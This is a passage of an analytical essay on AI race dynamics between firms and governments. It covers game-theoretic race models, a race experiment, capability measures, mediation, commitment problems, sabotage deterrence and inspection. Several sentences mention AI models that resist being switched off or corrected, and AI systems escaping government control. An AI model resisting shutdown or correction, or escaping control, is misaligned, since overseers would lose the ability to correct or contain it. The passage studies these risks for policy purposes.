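Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume that each side chooses its level of safety once. In a real race, rivals could watch each other and respond, which gives information another use. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop AI at full speed until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. Firms keep earning from what they have built unless a disaster ends all profits.

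A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as its own progress raises its profits at a higher rate than the rate of disaster. If further work would raise profits at a rate of 30% a year, the firm continues when the disaster rate is 20% a year and stops once that rate passes 30%.

To find how far a race can go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. This firm is too optimistic, because it expects further progress to increase its market share, but the shares do not change if its rival keeps pace. When both firms can see each other stop immediately, neither goes further than this imaginary firm would. Once they reach the point where it would stop, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

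In one of their examples, progress expands the market at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a firm level with its rival expects to gain another 0.5 through a larger share. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40%. The race can last at most about 3.5 years, when the disaster rate reaches 0.8. If progress did not affect market shares, the firms would stop after about one year. Firms can therefore still take on a good deal of extra risk even with perfect information about what a rival is doing.

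Delayed news that a rival has stopped makes the race worse. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, disasters occur at a rate of 1 a year, and the firm discounts the future at 10%. Racing until a disaster occurs is then a possible equilibrium if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With a disaster rate of 0.55, the threshold is 6 years. Faster news rules out an endless race, but each firm would still rather stop second, so both go too far, though by less the faster news arrives.

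All of this assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop, whatever happens. The outcome then depends on how much each firm trusts the other, as well as how soon it would find out. Trust means the probability that the rival is rational. The next table uses the same numbers, with a disaster rate of 1 a year.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Every equilibrium is an endless race | Stopping at once and racing are both possible | Stopping first can be worthwhile |
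|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | Trust below 7.3% | 7.3% to 25.9% | Above 25.9% |
| 12 months | Below 11.1% | Never | Above 11.1% |
| 6 months | Below 7.9% | Never | Above 7.9% |

Suppose two firms each put the chance that their rival is rational at 8.3%. With a delay of 40 months, both could stop at once, because waiting to check on the other would be too dangerous. With a delay of 12 months, waiting is safe enough that each prefers to see proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first and they race until disaster strikes. At 6 months, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first can be worthwhile again.

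The levels of trust are so low only because the example assumes extreme danger. For governments, the middle case is the worrying one, where surveillance is good enough that each side is tempted to wait but too slow for the side that goes first to benefit. Greater trust largely solves the problem. With a delay of 6 months and even odds that the rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is below 1%.

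The source of the danger matters too. If existing AI remains dangerous after development stops, stopping avoids only the extra risk from going further. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher level of background risk can prolong the race, because firms that expect disaster anyway have less to lose. Two governments that agreed AI was dangerous would therefore still need to know whether stopping would make them safer.

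### Progress inside companies

A rival can usually see the models a company has released, but not the ones it uses internally. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, discussed earlier, Fudenberg and Koh examine how long the delay between internal use and release can be before restraint breaks down. A firm that secretly speeds up has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 10% a year. Safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained AI development, and firms discount the future at 30%. Disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The formula gives the longest delay between building and releasing a model at which the firms can still hold AI development to the pace of safety research.

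| Disaster rate when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% | About 11 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

The more likely firms think a disaster is, the less they need to know about each other's progress to hold back. Even perfect knowledge will not restrain them if they believe the disaster rate is 4%, while at 10% they can hold back without it, so information about a rival's progress matters at rates in between.

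Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the delay. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company withheld much of the evidence, but rivals could still learn from the published estimate that its research had accelerated, which they would need to know to respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same disclosure could make a close race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's later model can make their restraint depend on what they see. Disclosure is therefore safer when it comes with an understanding about how each side will respond.

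### People who can watch their rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race game online, in pairs, as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development, which also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize of 100 units.

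Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all earnings from the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time had a 45% chance of losing those earnings.

In their planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, the experimenters found no significant difference in how often players chose unsafe development. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The clearest pattern, from a later exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in one of the full statistical models.

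The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, a lead was estimated to increase the odds of an unsafe choice.

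Every player could see both sides' last choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot show what hiding this information would do. It does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness, and perhaps its caution, when they can see it. The experiment found no difference in restraint between 60% and 90% risk, so a higher agreed risk may not always produce more restraint. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas loss of control over AI would hurt both sides, which gives each a reason to care about the other's safety that these players did not have.

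### Speed and clarity

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about how fast AI should develop. Sarah Kreps, who worries most about the uncertain period before AGI arrives, thinks a faster race could be safer if rivals could see each other's progress. Governments and companies would need to reveal only some signs of that progress, such as test results and the scale of training. Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

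Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because companies in a hurry neglect safety. In 2025 he observed that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a leading model before release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict before leaders understand what is happening.

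Kreps is mainly concerned with what rivals know about each other's strength and intentions, and Brundage with whether anyone has time to make AI safe. Rivals could know exactly who is ahead and still have no time to find out whether the winner's system will obey its owner. Knowing more about each other's strength would then remove one cause of war while the danger of losing control of AI grew.

Kreps's argument also depends on progress being both fast and open, and Kreps concedes that a country that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Since Kreps wrote, progress has been fast, but much of it has been hidden, as the surprise at METR's findings about Anthropic showed. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right,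 the uncertain period may be short whatever governments do, and the more urgent task is to use that period to learn about the danger.

### Learning how dangerous AI is

Better information about danger can also make restraint harder. In the earlier bargaining example with two confident rivals, a deal required both to put the risk of catastrophe at about 12% or more. Suppose both first estimate the risk at 30%, so a deal is possible. They then jointly run the test described earlier, which is right 80% of the time.

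A warning from the test would raise the rivals' estimate of the chance of danger to 63%, and a deal would still be possible. But 62% of the time the test would be clean, their estimate would fall to 10%, and they would race. In 6 cases out of 100, they would race with a dangerous technology because an honest test had missed the danger. Without the test, they could have avoided the race in every case.

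Now suppose the governments start with an estimate of 5%, which is too low for a deal. The test would give a warning 23% of the time, and a warning would raise their estimate to about 17%, making a deal possible. The test would catch four of the five dangerous cases expected in every hundred. Testing is therefore most useful to governments that initially think the danger is small, as many policymakers seem to.

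Governments that are already worried would do better to agree on terms before the test, including what each result would oblige them to do. They could then slow down after a warning without renegotiating who gives up what. If the agreement called for continued restraint even after a clean result, they would still be tempted to abandon it.

### Evaluators, incident reports and common measures

Brundage suggests that rivals begin with joint research on AI safety, talks between safety teams, visits to each other's laboratories, and advance notice of major new models. Some of these steps would reveal much more about relative strength than others. A laboratory visit might expose trade secrets. Researchers from both countries could avoid revealing either side's best work by testing a model that anyone can download, but they would learn less about the most advanced systems, which governments most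 need to understand.

Outside evaluators can examine those systems and choose what to publish. They could report that a model resists being switched off without revealing how it was built or how quickly its successor is improving. Brundage argues that governments will accept inspection more readily if it reveals little beyond the facts it is meant to establish. Counting computer chips reveals too little, because even an exact map of the world's data centres would not show who controls them or what they are running.

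An incident channel mainly carries information about danger. The one that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could help with the mistake described earlier, in which two countries each get a warning and assume the other's test was clean. If each reported its warning, they would discover the error.

The channel will not work this way if governments use it only to ask about each other's accidents. A country might also conceal an incident if reporting it would reveal an unreleased system. Reports would be easier to believe if both sides agreed in advance on what to report, because neither could then time a frightening report to its own advantage.

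A common measure of capability would serve a different purpose, which is to let companies set shared limits. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require adequate safeguards before anyone passes each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

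Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If a company can improve its models in ways the measure misses, a good score will not reassure its rivals.

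Perplexity also does not measure danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if one was much more likely to resist correction. Rivals could still use perplexity to decide when they must all stop and check their safeguards, as OpenAI's leaders proposed. If companies used it to rank their models, they might learn only that the race is close.

### What a mediator could achieve

Governments might reveal more to a neutral mediator than to each other. Fey and Ramsay have studied what mediation can achieve, using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with what any set of rules could achieve. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fey and Ramsay's 2011 work showed that a completely peaceful outcome is possible only if the combined cost of war is large enough.

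The earlier example in which B might be weak or strong shows why. If fighting costs each side 0.1, a strong B will accept no less than 0.5 of the prize. A mediator who cannot check B's strength must give a weak B the same share, because otherwise a weak B would claim to be strong. That leaves at most 0.5 for A, which expects 0.54 from fighting. A mediator can guarantee peace only if the combined cost of fighting is at least 0.24, because A's and a strong B's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.24.

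If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, the mediator could propose terms that everyone would prefer to fighting, but A would do better on average by making its own risky demand. A would agree to mediation only if it could not make that demand or got something else in return. An evaluator who could verify B's strength would be more useful than a mediator who could only pass on messages. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, verification would let A and B agree on a share for A, between 0.3 and 0.5 if B is strong or between 0.7 and 0.9 if B is weak.

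A shared fear of catastrophe can make agreement possible despite private information. Suppose the only drawback of racing is the risk of a catastrophe, and that catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better than losing. If both sides put the risk at about 7% or more, a mediator could find terms that A and B would both prefer to racing, whether B is weak or strong. Without a mediator, A would still gamble on B being weak until the shared estimate reached about 17%. Above that, A would make an offer that even a strong B would accept, without learning how strong B was.

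## Why restraint can fail even when estimates agree

Verifying each other's strength can help rivals settle on terms, but the terms also have to last. If one side expects to become much stronger, it may later demand more than it agreed to, and its rival can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, the second of Fearon's two explanations for war. It can prevent a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, even when they agree about every probability.

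### A promise the rising side cannot keep

Suppose A is growing stronger relative to B. They have a small prize to divide now, worth t, and a larger one to divide later, worth 1. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes, and A wins with probability p. If they keep the peace, A's chance of winning a later war rises to p + s, where s is the shift in power. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, whenever it happens. Both sides know all of these numbers.

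B expects (1 − p)(1 + t) − b from fighting now. To persuade B to wait, A can hand over all of today's prize and promise a share of the later one. But once A is stronger, it could get p + s − a by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The most it can credibly promise to leave B is 1 − (p + s − a). B therefore attacks now if

(1 − p)(1 + t) − b > t + 1 − (p + s − a),

which simplifies to

s > a + b + pt.

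When today's prize is tiny compared with the later one, the condition is close to s > a + b. The costs a + b are also the width of the bargaining range in the original model. A deal therefore fails when the coming shift in power is larger than the total costs of fighting now.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a general version of this condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the sides have to divide minus what they could secure by force.

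Suppose A has a 0.4 chance of winning now and would have a 0.8 chance later. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and today's prize is worth 0.1.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Peace, with the most A can credibly promise | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Peace, if A could bind itself to an even split later | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both sides would prefer the binding deal to war, but B attacks because nothing would force A to keep it. The two sides are not mutually optimistic, since their estimates of their own present chances of winning add up to exactly one. B would keep the peace only if A's later chance of winning were no higher than 0.64.

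Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear a later attack. He also thinks Blainey's theory misleads here, because the sides' agreement about power is part of the reason for the war. If B wrongly believed that A's chance would rise only to 0.6, B would expect 0.6 from peace and would not attack. Similarly, a trailing country that is too confident of catching up may keep the peace.

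German leaders faced a version of this problem in 1914. They feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, which could tear Austria-Hungary apart. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

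Shifts in power as large as the theory requires may be uncommon. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that such shifts can look implausible, since a country losing ground can spend more on arms to make up some of the loss. A country falling behind in AI could likewise buy more chips, but this would help little if its rival were already using AI to speed up AI development.

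### What superintelligence does to earlier promises

If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, the shift in power could hardly be larger. Its chance of winning a later war would be close to 1, and it would lose almost nothing by fighting. It could take the whole later prize, so no promise to share it would be credible. If the two countries were evenly matched today and the present prize were worth 0.1 of the later one, the trailing country would do better to attack unless its losses from attacking exceeded 0.45 of the later prize.

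States usually have reasons to keep their word. Breaking a treaty can cost them trade, allies and the trust they need for the next agreement. But those penalties work only if other countries can still impose them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it gained such an advantage. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

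Repeated dealings do not solve the problem either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation does little to deter them, because the victim would be dead. A country that secretly broke a pause and reached superintelligence first might be just as safe from retaliation.

Commitment problems may be a greater danger between AI rivals than private information, mainly because satellites and spies can reveal a good deal about a rival's programme but cannot guarantee what the rival will do with a decisive advantage. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the benefits of superintelligence and leave other countries alone, those countries would much rather accept that than risk a nuclear war. Better intelligence could even make an attack more likely, by showing the trailing country exactly how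 fast it was falling behind.

Powell also gives priority to commitment problems, based on historical cases. Many civil wars last for decades, long after each side has learned what the other can do. Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted, which is hard to explain as a failure of information. But Powell calls his emphasis on commitment a research "bet", and he allows that uncertainty may matter a great deal when bargaining first breaks down. The United States and China have barely begun to bargain over AI, so his evidence from long wars is little help in predicting which problem they will face first.

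Two states cannot share a decisive strategic advantage. Powell argues that bargaining over an indivisible prize is also a commitment problem. The states could agree to draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser could refuse to accept the result.

Concessions can create a commitment problem if they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. Sending China advanced chips in exchange for restraint would have the same drawback.

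Making concessions in instalments might help, because in Powell's analysis a concession makes war certain only if it causes a large shift in power at once. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession would have to change the probability of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

Delaney considers one way the leader might bind itself. The United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. China would also have to be sure that the rule existed and would survive later training, which is difficult when developers cannot yet guarantee how their own systems will behave.

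### Sabotage before the advantage arrives

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The logic is the same as in preventive war, but the attacker loses less. A cyberattack on a data centre might bring the attacker losses worth far less than 0.45 of the prize, provided it did not lead to a wider war.

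Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that states tie the threat specifically to AI systems doing AI research without people. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think today's projects are easy targets because the largest data centres are difficult to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

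Critics at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still slow a determined rival, because protecting data centres takes money away from research, and that it could also steer the rival towards less alarming methods.

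They also see sabotage as a possible route to an agreement, because two countries that could each disable the other's project would have some way to enforce a deal. In the two-period model, B attacks now because it will be too weak to resist later. If B could count on detecting a violation and stopping it before A's power grew, it could wait.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a standoff based on mutual threats of sabotage is stable only while countries can see each other's projects and still damage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Cheaper training or better-protected data centres could end the standoff, and a country that expected this would have a reason to attack while it still could.

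Delaney gives rough probabilities for the case in which China threatens an American project, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence, and the same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The multiplication treats the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

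### Whether nuclear weapons would limit the shift

These arguments for preventive action depend on how far superintelligence would shift the balance of power. Fearon doubts that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that a state fearing a disarming strike could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide missile submarines in inland lakes.

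Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker. Nuclear weapons make such conflict more like an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. Even a country with AGI and a far larger economy could not dictate terms on matters that a nuclear-armed rival considered vital.

If this is right, nuclear weapons ease the commitment problem by limiting the shift in power, s, and raising the costs of fighting, a and b. Suppose reaching superintelligence raised the leader's chance of prevailing only from 0.5 to 0.6. The shift of 0.1 would be smaller than the combined cost of 0.2, so the leader could credibly promise enough to prevent an attack. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic or to take extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first.

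Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon claims only that this is unlikely, and the history of countermeasures supports him, but nobody can test either forecast. He concedes that AGI might help a country seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. He also takes no position on whether AI systems acting on their own could threaten global security. A nuclear arsenal that deters Washington or Beijing would not obviously deter an AI system that had escaped both governments' control.

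Restraint also depends on how much each side expects superintelligence to shift the odds. Suppose Washington expects a shift of 0.1 and Beijing expects 0.4. If the combined cost of an attack is 0.2, Beijing has reason to attack even if Washington is right. A shared estimate would help if it were low. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. Mueller admits that governments have little control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

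### What inspectors would have to see

Even if neither country could gain a decisive advantage, an agreement would fail if one of them could cheat without the other noticing. Inspections can help, but they can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman treat this tension between transparency and security as a central obstacle to arms control.

Suppose each side gains 0.1 by keeping an agreement instead of racing. Undetected cheating would bring a further 0.3, but a side caught cheating would lose 0.2. Inspections then deter cheating only if they have at least a 60% chance of catching it. If inspections this reliable expose secrets worth 0.02 to each side, both still gain 0.08 from the agreement. If the secrets are worth 0.15, both would rather race, even though they agree about the danger and neither intends to cheat.

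Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is especially hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology is kept in separate facilities. AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian forms look almost identical. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. To tell the two forms apart, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and how a country uses its models.

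Under one proposal, leading states and companies would give up on controlling AI itself and agree to keep military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware or digital watermarks. That might make military competition more predictable, but it would do little about a civilian system that escaped human control.

An agreement to slow all advanced AI would avoid part of the verification problem, because inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian uses. They would still need to know whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Brundage sees some promise in combining special hardware with software checks. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare the computing a company accounted for with the most its chips could have done, and see how much was unexplained. Brundage thinks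 this is feasible for the most advanced systems, though not for every smaller one.

Detecting a violation also doesn't help if nobody can respond in time. Brundage mentions trade penalties and chips that could be switched off remotely if a buyer broke the rules. Remote switches would give the United States a quick way to punish China, but China has no obvious equivalent as long as American companies rely mostly on American-designed chips. An agreement that only one side can enforce may leave the other in B's position.

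### Two executives who wanted to slow down

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied, "I think so." Amodei, of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that and thought it would be better for the world, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed down.

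Here two leading competitors shared a concern but had no agreement, as the commitment explanation predicts. However, the executives gave up nothing by making these remarks, and they were asked to assume that everyone else would comply. The remarks also reflect only two people's views. A pause would have required other companies and at least two governments to take part, and some of them may have been more confident of winning or of controlling AI.

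Amodei's objection could also refer to either of two problems. If each company would break a pause once its rivals were keeping it, the pause needs enforcement. If each would keep a pause as long as its rivals did, the companies need only reassurance that the others are keeping it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, like the countries in the RAND model, have the second problem once the danger is great enough, though the firms can still keep racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has decided to stop.

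### Telling the causes apart

Two hypothetical questions can separate disagreement from a commitment problem. The first is whether the deal would still fail if both sides had the same estimates. The second is whether it would still fail if they kept their original estimates but the deal were perfectly enforceable.

The bargaining model shows what to expect. Let e be the amount by which the two sides' estimates of their present chances of winning exceed one. If today's prize is small enough to ignore, B attacks when

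e + s > a + b.

Giving both sides the same estimates reduces e to zero. Making the deal enforceable removes s, because A can no longer use its future strength to demand more. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as in the table, a deal is possible only when what remains on the left side is no more than 0.2.

| Excess optimism, e | Shift in power, s | Same estimates | Enforceable deal | What blocks the deal |
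|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | Succeeds | Fails | Disagreement |
| 0 | 0.3 | Fails | Succeeds | Commitment |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | Succeeds | Succeeds | The two combined |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Fails | Fails | Each by itself |

In the third row, neither problem alone would prevent a deal, so either better information or better enforcement would be enough to make one possible, and it makes little sense to ask which problem is the real cause. In the last row, rivals who solved one problem would still fight because of the other, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the solved problem had never mattered.

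The test is harder to apply to the United States and China. If they negotiated terms that both liked and then gave up because they could not agree on inspections, that would point to a commitment problem. They have not got that far. Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that differing beliefs or aims stopped them earlier. But governments may not propose a deal they expect to be unenforceable, as with Russia's unmade promise in 1914, so the absence of serious talks fits either explanation.

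The two causes also reinforce each other, because a side that is confident of winning has more to gain by breaking a deal. In the earlier example from Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 10% broke the agreement because it thought cheating would give it an 80% chance of winning. If it put that chance at 70%, cheating would be worth about 0.95 times as much as the agreement, and it would comply even without inspectors.
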